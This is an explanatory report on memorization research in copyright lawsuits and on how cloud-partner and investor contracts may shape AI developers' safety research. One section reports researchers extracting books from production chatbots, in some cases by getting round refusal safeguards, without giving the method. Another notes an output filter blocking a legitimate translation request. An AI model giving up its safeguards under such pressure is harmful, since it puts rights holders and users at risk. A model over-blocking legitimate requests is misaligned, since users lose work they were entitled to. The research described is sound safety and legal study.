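Privacy researchers can work with a lower bound. One recovered record is enough to show that a hospital can't safely release a model, so it makes sense to count only the certain cases and to test under the worst conditions. But a copyright court needs to know whether the model copied a particular painting, how much of it, and how easily users can get the copy. Carlini thinks that researchers looking for copyrighted art might have found a much higher rate, but his team didn't run that experiment.

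### How lawyers and two courts used the studies

Copyright owners quote the papers too. One filing cites the diffusion paper's statement that such models are "explicitly trained to reconstruct the training set". Carlini agrees that this describes the mathematical function that training optimises, but says that developers don't want a product that reconstructs its training data. Getty Images, which sued over its stock photographs, accurately cited the paper as evidence that Stable Diffusion sometimes regenerates training images, but the researchers had found no Getty images among the copies.

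Programmers suing over GitHub's Copilot, an assistant that suggests code, quoted the 2022 study's finding that "Bigger Models Memorize More" to argue that Copilot was increasingly likely to output their code. Carlini points out that the finding applies to models trained in the same way, and that developers may later train smaller models or find ways to reduce memorization. The experiments used models without the additional training and software that go into a product like Copilot.

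The study did not persuade the court in the Copilot case. The court noted that the research did not focus solely on Copilot and did not examine the plaintiffs' code. It also quoted the study's statement that Copilot "rarely emits memorized code in benign situations". The plaintiffs had tried and failed to make Copilot produce an identical copy of their code.

In the artists' case, DeviantArt, an art-sharing site and one of the defendants, cited the 109 images in seeking to have the claims dismissed. It argued that if so few heavily duplicated images came out, the model could not plausibly reproduce the plaintiffs' work. In *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let the copyright claims go ahead. Judge William Orrick considered it inappropriate at that stage to rely on the defendants' account of the sample and its meaning. JIPEL,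 a law journal at New York University, reports that he also noted a claim by Stability AI's chief executive that the company had compressed 100,000 gigabytes of pictures into a two-gigabyte file that could "recreate" each one.

The rulings favoured opposite sides, but they are compatible. The programmers could not produce an identical copy of their own code, so they offered a general study instead. The artists had other allegations and needed only a plausible claim. Carlini approves of how both courts read his work. But the cases are a warning to company lawyers that opponents may quote even a paper about privacy in a copyright suit.

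### Why averages hide individual books

The early studies mostly reported averages, but copyright claims concern particular works, so Cooper and colleagues measured memorization one book at a time. They tested 14 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection used to train several of the models. They chose half the books at random and the rest to include popular titles, obscure ones and works by authors suing Meta.

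The researchers repeated the 100-token test every ten characters through each book and calculated the share of the text that fell within passages the model was likely enough to reproduce. The table gives that share for the first Harry Potter book and for *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, the lead plaintiff against Meta.

| Model | Book | Probability of at least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
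|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Harry Potter | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | Harry Potter | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The thresholds explain why news reports gave such different figures for the same experiment. Understanding AI's *Meta's Llama 3.1 can recall 42 percent of the first Harry Potter* used an early version of the 50% measure. 404 Media's *Meta's AI Model 'Memorized' Huge Chunks of Books* reported 91%, which matches the 1% measure. The test supplies the correct opening of every passage, so neither figure means that a reader could get that much of the book just by asking the model for it.

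Cooper and colleagues then tried to recover the whole book, and Llama 3.1 70B generated a nearly exact copy from the book's first few words. They describe this as an extreme case. Most models had memorized little or nothing of most books, at least on this test.

Llama 3.1 70B memorized only about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from Books3, but it memorized virtually all of George Orwell's *1984*. An average can hide the same kind of variation in private data. If a hospital learned that a model could reproduce 0.6% of its files, it would still need to know whether the model could reproduce a sentence from each patient's record or the complete records of a few patients.

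Memorization also depended on how the developer had trained the model. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized about 49% of *The Alchemist*, compared with 4% and 6% for Chinese models of similar size from DeepSeek and Alibaba. Newer Llama models generally memorized more of a given book than older ones of the same size. Understanding AI suggests that the growth in training data, from 1.4 trillion tokens for Llama 1 to 15 trillion for Llama 3, may be part of the reason. Meta might also have trained on some books repeatedly, or picked up long quotations from fan sites. Meta had not answered the outlet's questions by publication.

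The results weaken arguments on both sides. They undermine the claim that a model retains only statistical patterns, and they suggest that some models could count as derivative works of some books. But Cooper and colleagues argue that this variation makes class actions ill-suited to claims about memorization, since J.K. Rowling and Kadrey are in very different positions. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor who co-wrote the paper, was on Meta's legal team until January 2025.

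### Extracting books from products

Outsiders find it harder to test a product such as Claude or ChatGPT because they cannot see the probabilities and the developer may block copied text. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried to recover 13 books, 11 of them still in copyright in the US, from four products in August and September 2025. The table gives their best results for the first Harry Potter book.

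| Model | Developer | Share of the book recovered | Did the researchers have to get round safeguards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google DeepMind | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | xAI | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 4.0% | Yes |

They counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words, so short coincidental matches could not raise the score. As expected, their attempt failed on a novel published in July 2025, after all four models had been trained.

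The table can't be used to rank the products, because the researchers used different settings for each and don't claim to have extracted as much as possible from any of them. Most of their experiments on copyrighted books recovered 10% or less of the text. Recovering Harry Potter from Claude cost about $120, which is more than the price of a paperback. For Gemini the cost was $2.44.

The researchers reported their results to the four companies on 9 September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing them. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the notice. By 29 November, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in Anthropic's own app, but developers regularly retire old models, and Ahmed and colleagues do not claim that their findings were the reason. When the 90 days ended, the procedure still worked on some of the systems. These percentages do not apply to the newer models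 that developers have since released.

The study is relevant to safety as well as copyright because it tested the safeguards in products the companies were selling. A user who can get around a refusal to recite a novel might be able to get around other refusals too, although a company may protect much more heavily against requests for help with weapons.

These experiments also provide little evidence of what ordinary users receive. OpenAI may have measured that in its private evaluations, but outsiders have no comparable set of conversations. The Atlantic's *AI's Memorization Crisis* (2026) cites research in which 8–15% of model-generated text also appeared word for word on the web. Much of that overlap could be common phrases, so the percentage doesn't measure infringement.

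### Whether the model itself is a copy

According to The Atlantic, OpenAI told the US Copyright Office in 2023 that its models "do not store copies of the information that they learn from", and Google wrote that a model contains no copy of its training data. By then, researchers, including some at Google, had been publishing evidence of memorization for about three years. One could defend the companies' statements by reading "copy" narrowly, as a file that someone can open. Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) write in *The Files are in the Computer* that courts, companies and scholars talk past one another because the meaning of memorization is ambiguous.

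On 11 November 2025, a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by the German music-licensing organisation GEMA. According to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), the court held that OpenAI had infringed copyright both by memorizing song lyrics in its models and by reproducing them in ChatGPT's answers. The court accepted memorization as an established finding of technical research. MediaLaws' *GEMA v OpenAI* describes the court's test as whether the model can demonstrably regenerate the work. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*, adds that the European exception for text and data mining covered the preparation of the training data but not the training itself. OpenAI's appeal was pending when Ahmed and colleagues published in January 2026.

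Under the Munich test, a developer that measures memorization creates direct evidence of infringement, even if no user has ever seen the memorized text. US courts have so far been less receptive to the argument that a model is itself a copy. A US court that accepted this argument could order the developer to stop distributing the model or to destroy it.

US plaintiffs have also had trouble supplying the evidence. Ahmed and colleagues note that in the first two US decisions on training language models, in cases against Anthropic and Meta, neither group of authors had shown substantial extraction of their books. The judge in Meta's case cited expert testimony that Llama could reproduce no more than 50 tokens from any of the plaintiffs' books, The Atlantic reports. Researchers have since recovered more than 10,000 words of an essay by Coates from Llama 3.1 70B. Cooper and colleagues list Coates's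 book among the plaintiffs' works and found that the model had memorized most of it. Published research can therefore affect what a court believes about a product, so developers have a reason to care whether it is done.

### Unlearning, benchmarks and filters

Legal risk does not always discourage research that mentions copyright. In October 2023, two Microsoft researchers, Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich, published "Who's Harry Potter?", which opens with the legal problem of copyrighted training data. They tried to make a small Llama model forget the Harry Potter books through unlearning. After about an hour of additional training on a single chip, the model could no longer discuss the books properly but did almost as well as before on ordinary tests. Later researchers found that some of the knowledge remained.

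Copyrighted works are a convenient test case for unlearning researchers, because anyone can check whether a model still knows a famous story. The 2024 benchmark MUSE, which university researchers built with a colleague at Google, used Harry Potter books and news articles to compare eight unlearning methods. It tests whether a model still recites or knows the material, whether an outsider can tell that the material was in the training data, and how well the model works afterwards. Most of the methods reduced recitation, but only one avoided serious privacy leaks, and many made the model worse.

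Those results matter to a patient who wants her records removed from a hospital's model, and to safety researchers who want to remove a model's knowledge of dangerous pathogens. They also give developers reason not to treat unlearning as a finished remedy. Stout, who argues that memorization is rare and that privacy law should focus on a model's outputs, also calls unlearning techniques immature.

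General safety benchmarks also cover copyright. HarmBench, which the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and university researchers released in 2024, tests whether models refuse harmful requests, and 100 of its 510 test cases ask for copyrighted text. These cases are useful for comparing safeguards because a program can check an answer against the original, while judging whether chemical instructions would work is much harder. AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, includes intellectual property among its 12 hazard categories, along with weapons, privacy and self-harm.

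A model can pass the copyright tests in either benchmark by refusing requests, however much text it has memorized. The tests measure what a product does for its users, and a good result helps the developer in court, so it is unsurprising that an industry group was willing to include copyright.

Output filters offer a similar legal advantage. A filter that recognises copied passages can also block private details or passwords if the developer lists them, and developers use related software to stop dangerous answers. But filters can also block legitimate uses. In Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright in Formaldehyde*, a critic of the Munich ruling reports that ChatGPT would no longer output the disputed lyrics, even when asked to translate the judgment that quotes them. Filters also leave the text in the model, so they offer no protection if someone steals the model's parameters.

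Filters also make memorization harder for outsiders to detect. Understanding AI points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have increasingly restricted access to the token scores that let Cooper and colleagues test whole books efficiently. Copyright may have contributed to these restrictions, but security is also a good explanation. In 2024, Carlini and others used such scores to recover part of a production model, and OpenAI and Google changed their services in response.

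Lemley worries that copyright law could discourage companies from releasing open-weight models, which are the ones researchers can examine most thoroughly. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told 404 Media that courts could treat developers better if they had prevented extensive memorization. Such a rule would give developers a reason to measure memorization and show the results to a judge.

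### Developers' own measurements

Meta and Google have voluntarily published measurements of how often their models reproduced passages from their training data, Meta in its July 2024 report on Llama 3 and Google in its March 2025 report on Gemma 3. Meta published its results a year after Kadrey and other authors sued it, which is evidence against the idea that a copyright suit stops a company from publishing on memorization. Google counted both exact matches and near matches, in which up to a tenth of the text could differ. It also checked the reproduced text for personal information and reported finding none.

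Stout, citing the two reports, puts the rate in recent evaluations at about 1–4% of the passages tested. He adds that newer models often copy less than earlier ones. Cooper and colleagues found that, within Meta's series, newer models copied more of individual books. Both findings can be true, because memorizing a few more novels hardly changes an average over trillions of tokens.

An average is also relatively safe to publish. Authors can't use it to find out whether the model memorized their books, and a low figure supports the argument that copying is rare. Meta and Google may simply have used the standard scientific measure, which predates most of the lawsuits, but neither published the book-by-book results that would have been most useful to a plaintiff.

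Llama and Gemma are weaker counterexamples than closed models would be, because they are also open-weight and Meta and Google could not have kept the results secret for long. But Ahmed and colleagues also cite a 2024 report on Gemini, whose parameters Google keeps private, as using the standard test. Anthropic and OpenAI would be more informative cases because they have mostly sold closed models.

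The reports on Llama 3 and Gemma 3 show what two developers were willing to publish in 2024 and early 2025. A company's policy can change with its legal position, so the reports shouldn't be used as a counterexample for 2026. Stout still relied on them for his "recent" figures in February 2026, but that doesn't show that developers had stopped publishing newer ones.

The most direct claim of interference by lawyers comes from several researchers who told The Atlantic that company lawyers had censored or impeded research on memorization. None would discuss the cases on the record, for fear of retaliation. The article names no company or project, so readers cannot check whether the lawyers blocked a whole study, removed a paragraph or asked for a delay. It is also unclear whether the lawyers were worried about copyright, privacy or trade secrets.

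## What contracts with cloud partners and investors require

The researchers who complained to The Atlantic blamed lawyers inside their own companies. Cloud partners and outside investors don't manage a developer's researchers, so any influence they have comes mostly from their contracts with the developer. Few outsiders have read those contracts. The best public accounts come from a US regulator that obtained some of them, the partners' own announcements, and the documents Anthropic filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public.

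### Clauses in three partnerships

In January 2024, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition and consumer protection law, ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic to supply documents about their partnerships. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) presents the staff's findings on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. The staff focused mainly on competition, not safety research. They blacked out trade secrets and often wrote only that "at least one" partnership contained a term, so readers can rarely tell whose contract it was. *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025) agrees with only part of the report. Ferguson was one of five commissioners, and a second joined him.

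All three partnerships required the developer to spend much of the partner's investment on the partner's own cloud, which the FTC staff call circular spending. Google, for example, had reportedly invested $2.55 billion in Anthropic, which had promised to buy at least $3 billion of Google's cloud services. One cloud company wrote internally that it risked little by building data centres for its developer, because it could use the capacity itself or sell it to someone else.

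A spending commitment puts pressure on a developer to favour products over safety research because products bring in money to pay the bill, which most safety experiments don't. The commitment does not in itself favour products, because the developer can use the computing power for training, answering customers or storage, and an interpretability experiment would presumably count towards the total too.

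Exclusivity and parity clauses affect release dates more directly. A parity clause entitles the partner to whatever the developer offers elsewhere. One cloud company described its "core ask" as getting models and updates at the same time as everyone else. In at least one partnership, the developer could not release a new model through its own service before launching it on the partner's cloud, or keep a substantially better model for its direct customers. If a safety team asks for another month of tests under these terms, both the developer and the partner lose sales. The clause could also make it harder for a developer to launch cautiously by trying a model on a few direct customers first, unless the contract exempts trials.

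Several partnerships gave the cloud company a share of the developer's revenue, which gives it another reason to want an early release. But a partner that also owns shares stands to lose a great deal if an unsafe product ruins the developer, so it has a reason not to rush.

At least one contract let the partner's executives advise the developer, and at least one gave the partner advance notice of important decisions. According to the FTC staff, partners have used such rights to varying degrees. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until 2024, and one person sat on both companies' boards for more than three years. Someone who hears about an unwelcome study before publication can object informally. The objection would not appear in the contract, and the developer could ignore it, though that might be harder if the objector's company supplies its computing power.

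The cloud partners also obtained confidential technical information, including model specifications, development methods and processes for testing and deploying models. At least one partnership let employees of one company work inside the other, and a company called this "the primary vehicle" for passing on know-how. One cloud company planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs. A developer might therefore hesitate to write down a valuable method that a competitor has the right to read. Sharing safety methods could be beneficial, however, since a technique that makes OpenAI's models harder to misuse could do the same for Microsoft's.

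### Microsoft and OpenAI before October 2025

OpenAI's first negotiations with Microsoft became public through a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor, xAI. In September 2016, Sam Altman emailed Musk about Microsoft's offer of cheap computing power. Microsoft's draft asked OpenAI to promote Microsoft's cloud tools, and Musk objected. Altman then reported that Microsoft had dropped the clause and that either side could leave at any time. OpenAI, then a small nonprofit with little to bargain with, had refused to give a cloud partner some say over its public statements. However, the clause concerned marketing, and the deal involved only about $50 million.

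By 2019, OpenAI needed far more computing power, and Microsoft became its exclusive cloud provider. When the companies renewed the arrangement in January 2023, Microsoft announced that its Azure cloud would run all of OpenAI's work "across research, products and API services", according to the FTC report. Because the exclusivity explicitly covered research, a safety team that ran short of chips could not simply rent some from Google. In return, OpenAI got equipment it could hardly have afforded alone, including a supercomputer built exclusively for OpenAI, which Microsoft ranked among the five largest publicly known in 2020.

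Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology mattered as much as its control over OpenAI's supply of computing power. In November 2023, days after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella said that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft had "all of the rights to continue the innovation". The board could stop OpenAI from releasing a model, but by Nadella's account it could not stop Microsoft from continuing to work with the technology it already had.

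Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review new models for serious risks before release. In June 2024, the New York Times reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said he had been told that Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without the board's approval. Microsoft at first denied that the test had used an OpenAI model, but later acknowledged that it had used one and that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand. The Times was already suing both companies when it published the report, but Microsoft's acknowledgment supports Kokotajlo's central claim.

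The episode is stronger evidence about how well a partnership can enforce its safety rules than about its effect on research, because nobody has shown that Microsoft suppressed a test result. A joint board could even improve research by giving a second group of experts a reason to ask for more tests, but only if both companies bring their models to it.

### A contract that depended on a research finding

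Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology originally excluded artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI's charter defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Before October 2025, OpenAI alone decided when it had reached AGI, according to PPC Land. Research on a model's capabilities could therefore affect who was allowed to sell it.

In a complaint filed in February 2024, Musk asked a California court to declare that GPT-4 was already AGI and so fell outside Microsoft's licence. He quoted a 2023 paper in which Microsoft's own researchers wrote that GPT-4 could reasonably be viewed as an early, incomplete version of AGI. Musk withdrew the suit that June, before the court had ruled on the claim, and brought a different one in federal court two months later. His use of the paper would still give a cautious lawyer at Microsoft or OpenAI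 a reason to read drafts about a model's capabilities more closely.

OpenAI sometimes had an incentive to overstate its technology's capabilities, because a finding of AGI would have freed it from a large part of its obligations. Microsoft would have preferred a finding that the technology hadn't yet reached AGI. Each company therefore had a reason to doubt the other's evaluations, and outsiders had some reason to doubt both companies' research.

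### The agreements of October 2025 and April 2026

Microsoft and OpenAI rewrote their contract in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation. Microsoft received a stake of about 27%, worth roughly $135 billion (Mohamed, 2025, *Ahead of AGI, Microsoft and OpenAI Redefine Their Partnership*). The new contract required an independent panel of experts to verify any claim to have reached AGI. The companies revised the terms again six months later, and Microsoft (2026) published a summary.

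| Term | 2019–2023 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud services | Microsoft is the exclusive provider | Microsoft gives up its right of first refusal to supply computing power, but keeps exclusive rights to sell access to the models until AGI | OpenAI may sell through any cloud, but products normally launch first on Azure |
| Deciding when OpenAI has reached AGI | OpenAI decides | A panel must verify it | Payments no longer depend on it |
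| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | A share of revenue | The share continues until the panel verifies AGI | The share continues through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Exclusive | Exclusive until AGI | Non-exclusive, through 2032 |

The April revision removed much of the incentive to argue over AGI, because OpenAI now pays the same percentage whatever its models can do. THE Journal's *Microsoft and OpenAI Announce Revised Alliance, Loosening Exclusive Ties* (2026) adds that Microsoft no longer has to work out how it would respond if OpenAI reached AGI. A researcher's report that a model is unusually capable may still worry her employer, but it is much less likely to start a dispute over revenue.

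OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue, up to a cap. The share is 20%, according to a CNBC report cited by SiliconANGLE (2026). If a new model would bring in $1 billion in its first three months (an invented figure), delaying it by three months would cost Microsoft $200 million and OpenAI $800 million. Once OpenAI's payments reach the cap, a delay no longer reduces what Microsoft receives, but the companies have not published how high the cap is.

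The clause most closely related to research gives Microsoft rights to OpenAI's research methods. Under the October agreement, these rights cover internal methods and model development and last until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*. The same agreement lifted a ban on Microsoft pursuing AGI without OpenAI, so OpenAI must share confidential methods with a company that may use them to compete with it. The April summary covers models and products but not research methods, so it's unclear whether this right has changed.

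Sharing its methods with Microsoft might make it easier for OpenAI to publish them, since Microsoft would learn nothing new from the paper. But publication would still give the methods to Google and Anthropic, and a manager who is already uneasy about Microsoft's access may want to keep something back from everyone else.

### The missing term of the Azure commitment

In October 2025, OpenAI also agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services (Microsoft, 2025). Neither company published the period over which OpenAI must spend it. Spread evenly, the commitment would be $50 billion a year over five years or $25 billion a year over ten, so outsiders can't tell how much it constrains OpenAI's decisions without knowing the period.

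OpenAI's agreement with Amazon is easier to judge. THE Journal reports that in early 2026 it added $100 billion over eight years, an average of $12.5 billion a year, to an existing $38 billion contract. A prospectus would probably reveal more about both contracts, but OpenAI has filed only a confidential one, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* reports that OpenAI has put off its listing until next year.

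### What Anthropic owes each year

Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026 and amended it a week later. According to Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, Anthropic commits in the amended version to pay Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110.0 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion, whether or not it uses the cloud capacity. It owes the money only as the cloud companies deliver that capacity.

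The Amazon contract runs through April 2036. If Anthropic spends less than the minimum, it must pay the difference, and it can cancel only if Amazon commits a material breach, as Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b* explains. The end date suggests a ten-year contract that began with the deal the two companies announced on 20 April 2026. On that assumption the average is

$110 billion ÷ 10 = $11 billion a year.

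When the companies announced the deal, Anthropic put its run-rate revenue (a recent period's sales scaled up to a full year) at more than $30 billion, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. The Amazon commitment equaled up to 37% of that figure, but about 2.4 times Anthropic's actual 2025 revenue of $4.6 billion. The two ratios differ because revenue had grown so fast, and Anthropic was betting that most of that growth would last.

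The Amazon contract alone would not force Anthropic to cut a safety test short. If the company delayed a new model by three months, it would owe Amazon about $2.75 billion for those months, which it could afford. Its revenue was $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, and it would keep earning money from existing models while customers waited. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes figures showing that the company also had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June.

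Anthropic's computing costs will rise when its other contracts take effect. Tom's Hardware estimates that the company's five largest computing deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year, or nearly $26 billion a quarter, once the suppliers have delivered everything. That is more than twice Anthropic's annualized second-quarter revenue. Anthropic may manage this comfortably if revenue keeps growing quickly, but if growth stalls, a manager deciding whether to hold back a model will have to do so with the company in a much weaker financial position than today.

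Published totals for Anthropic's commitments vary because they count different things. Reuters reported at least $518 billion over a decade, about 80% of it non-cancellable or payable regardless of use, while MarketWatch counted up to $807 billion in potential spending. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* warns against treating the larger figure as fixed debt and notes that Anthropic left its own total out of the public filing.

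Customers have made no matching commitment and can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) notes in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Anthropic warns investors that slower growth could strain its finances and raise the risk of default, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. This gives the company a commercial reason to avoid safety scandals as well as delays, because a bank that loses confidence in Claude can switch to another model much faster than Anthropic can get out of a ten-year contract.

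### Conditions on funding and access to customers

Some of the partners' money comes with conditions. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Mint reports that Amazon has agreed to provide up to $15 billion in financing, in $5 billion portions that depend on computing-capacity milestones.

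If a safety problem delays a model and Anthropic misses one of Google's revenue targets, it could lose money it had planned to spend on the next model. A capacity milestone depends on data centres and chips, so a longer safety test wouldn't obviously put it at risk. Of the public terms, Google's revenue targets most clearly link a delayed release to a loss of funding, though the pressure they create depends on how ambitious they are.

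The partners also bring in customers. About $7.8 billion, or 48%, of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. All three also offer competing models. According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that they might favour their own products in pricing, placement or access to computing power. If Anthropic's researchers found a serious security flaw in how one partner's cloud handled AI agents, that partner could make them hesitate to publish even without a contractual veto, because it could list Claude less prominently in its catalogue. There is no public evidence that this has happened.

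Anthropic decides how to divide the computing power it buys. It spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion of that went to training, research and internal use. The company calls its computing power "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it splits the total. Customers want more than it can supply, so safety experiments use chips that might otherwise have served paying customers or the next model.

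No published contract term reserves computing power for safety research or limits how much of it safety researchers may use. The best-known promise of this kind, 20% of OpenAI's computing power for one safety team, came from OpenAI itself and not from a partner.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's cloud partners mostly hold Class N stock, which has the same economic rights as the shares on offer to the public but carries no vote, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Mint reports that Amazon can own no more than 12% of the company and has neither a board seat nor a board observer. Shares that a partner sells to an unrelated buyer generally become voting shares, but the buyer still couldn't outvote the founders.

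The trustees of a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, hold a special class of stock that generally lets them elect and remove a majority of the directors. They are meant to have no financial interest in the company, and to know about AI safety, national security, public policy or social enterprise. The seven founders together hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary stockholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

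In principle, this protects research from investors. If the directors delayed a model or published an embarrassing study, Amazon and Google could not vote them out. But the trust can influence a publication decision only through the directors it appoints, and it can't cancel a spending commitment. thezvi points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and describes it as "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". He thinks the founders will largely run the company as long as enough of them stay.

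A Los Angeles Times columnist takes a harsher view in *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), writing that public shareholders will have "zero voice". They will have one vote per share, but the founders' 50.1% means they can't win an ordinary vote if the founders oppose them. Research therefore depends heavily on what the founders want, because investors can do little to stop a study the founders value or to save one the founders come to see as a nuisance.

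The founders also face pressure from competitors, regardless of who holds the votes. According to thezvi, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. A company that believes this has a strong reason to devote computing power to capabilities, even if it had no cloud contracts.

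### Whether any contract restricts safety publication

None of the contract terms reported in the companies' announcements, the FTC report or the press accounts of Anthropic's prospectus forbids a developer from publishing safety research or gives a partner the right to approve it. The link between these contracts and what researchers publish is inferred from incentives.

The public evidence doesn't rule out such a clause. The announcements are summaries of a page or two, written to reassure investors and customers. The FTC staff found that one partnership gave the cloud company a right to contribute to certain decisions, but blacked out which ones. These might concern prices, data centres or releases. Anthropic attached 33 exhibits to its prospectus, but US rules let companies remove sensitive terms from contracts they file.

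Ordinary confidentiality clauses probably matter more than any explicit ban. Commercial contracts usually stop each side from revealing the other's secrets, and the partners share many. Amazon and Anthropic, for instance, design chips together. If a researcher discovered that a fault in one of those chips occasionally made a safety filter fail, she would probably need Amazon's permission to publish the details. A study of whether a model lies to its users would not raise this problem. Confidentiality is therefore most likely to affect research on hardware, security and incidents on a partner's cloud, and to leave most alignment research unaffected.

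The closest thing to a publicly known restriction is on releasing model weights. Under its October 2025 agreement with Microsoft, OpenAI "is now able to release open weight models that meet requisite capability criteria". Neither company has said publicly what those criteria are. The wording implies that Microsoft previously had some say over such releases, and may still have some over models that don't meet the criteria. OpenAI had already released two open-weight models that August, so the earlier terms can't have banned them outright. The condition matters for safety research because outsiders can examine open-weight models more closely than closed ones. But OpenAI may also have good safety reasons to keep its most capable models closed, so the contract may not be why it does so.

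Better evidence would be an email in which a partner asked a developer to drop a study, or a contract that required the partner's approval. The FTC staff describe no such request, but they weren't looking for one. Shane Jones, a Microsoft engineer who reported flaws in an OpenAI image model, complained about what his own employer told him to do, so his complaint isn't evidence of such a request either.

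### Partners' money and the effect of having several

Developers can reply that without these contracts there would be much less safety research to distort. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by June 2026. Its researchers can study the inner workings of a frontier model because the company could afford to train one, which few universities could do. The FTC staff also found that some discounts for developers were much larger than those cloud companies advertise. These discounts make experiments cheaper.

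This is a good reason not to want the partnerships to end. They may still distort research, because a company can do more safety research than it otherwise could and still choose topics that suit its revenue.

Developers can also argue that several partners are safer than one. Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, so no single supplier could shut down its research by cutting it off. OpenAI relied almost entirely on Microsoft in 2023. It can now sell through any cloud, and Amazon has agreed to invest up to $50 billion in it. A partner that objected to a paper about its own products would know that the developer could turn to another partner.

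That argument is strong when one partner has a particular grievance, but weak when the pressure comes from the general need for revenue, because commitments to different partners add up. Anthropic owes at least $276 billion to three cloud companies and would be under at least as much pressure to sell as if it owed the same amount to one. All three also earn money when Claude sells, so they share an interest in an early release. Leaving a partner is also expensive when the developer must pay for capacity even if it goes unused.

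An AI company can need its existing cloud partner's consent to add another. Microsoft reportedly considered suing Amazon and OpenAI over their cloud agreement, which some at Microsoft believed infringed its exclusive rights (Quartz, 2026). The April 2026 revision of Microsoft's contract with OpenAI resolved the dispute and let OpenAI use other clouds. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) reports that, in exchange for giving up exclusivity, Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of its revenue from reselling OpenAI's products. At the time, OpenAI's commitment to buy $250 billion of services from Microsoft was six months old.

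## What decisions on computing power, staff and releases show

Contracts determine what a developer owes its partners, but its managers still decide who gets the chips, what the staff work on and when a model is ready. These decisions are better evidence of the company's priorities than its public statements. Any company can say that safety comes first, but it loses revenue if it gives safety researchers chips that could have served paying customers, so it is less likely to do this for show.

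A company can give up revenue for safety and still do less safety research than it would have done without commercial pressure. Suppose a safety team asks for six more weeks of tests and the managers, worried about revenue, allow two. Outsiders may admire the company for giving up two weeks of sales. But if the managers would have allowed all six weeks without the commercial pressure, the company has also skipped four weeks of safety research, which outsiders can't see.

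### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out, within four years, how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised to use "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" on the problem.

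OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its computing power for safety research covered only what the company had secured by July 2023. Suppose that was 100 units (an invented figure). OpenAI was then promising 20 units in total, or 5 a year if it spread them evenly over four years. If the whole company was using 200 units a year by 2026, those 5 would be 2.5% of the total.

The announcement was also unclear about who would get the computing power. OpenAI introduced the new team and the 20% in the same sentence, but later in the announcement said it expected many teams to contribute. It more clearly excluded existing efforts to make products such as ChatGPT safer, saying the new team's work would be in addition to them.

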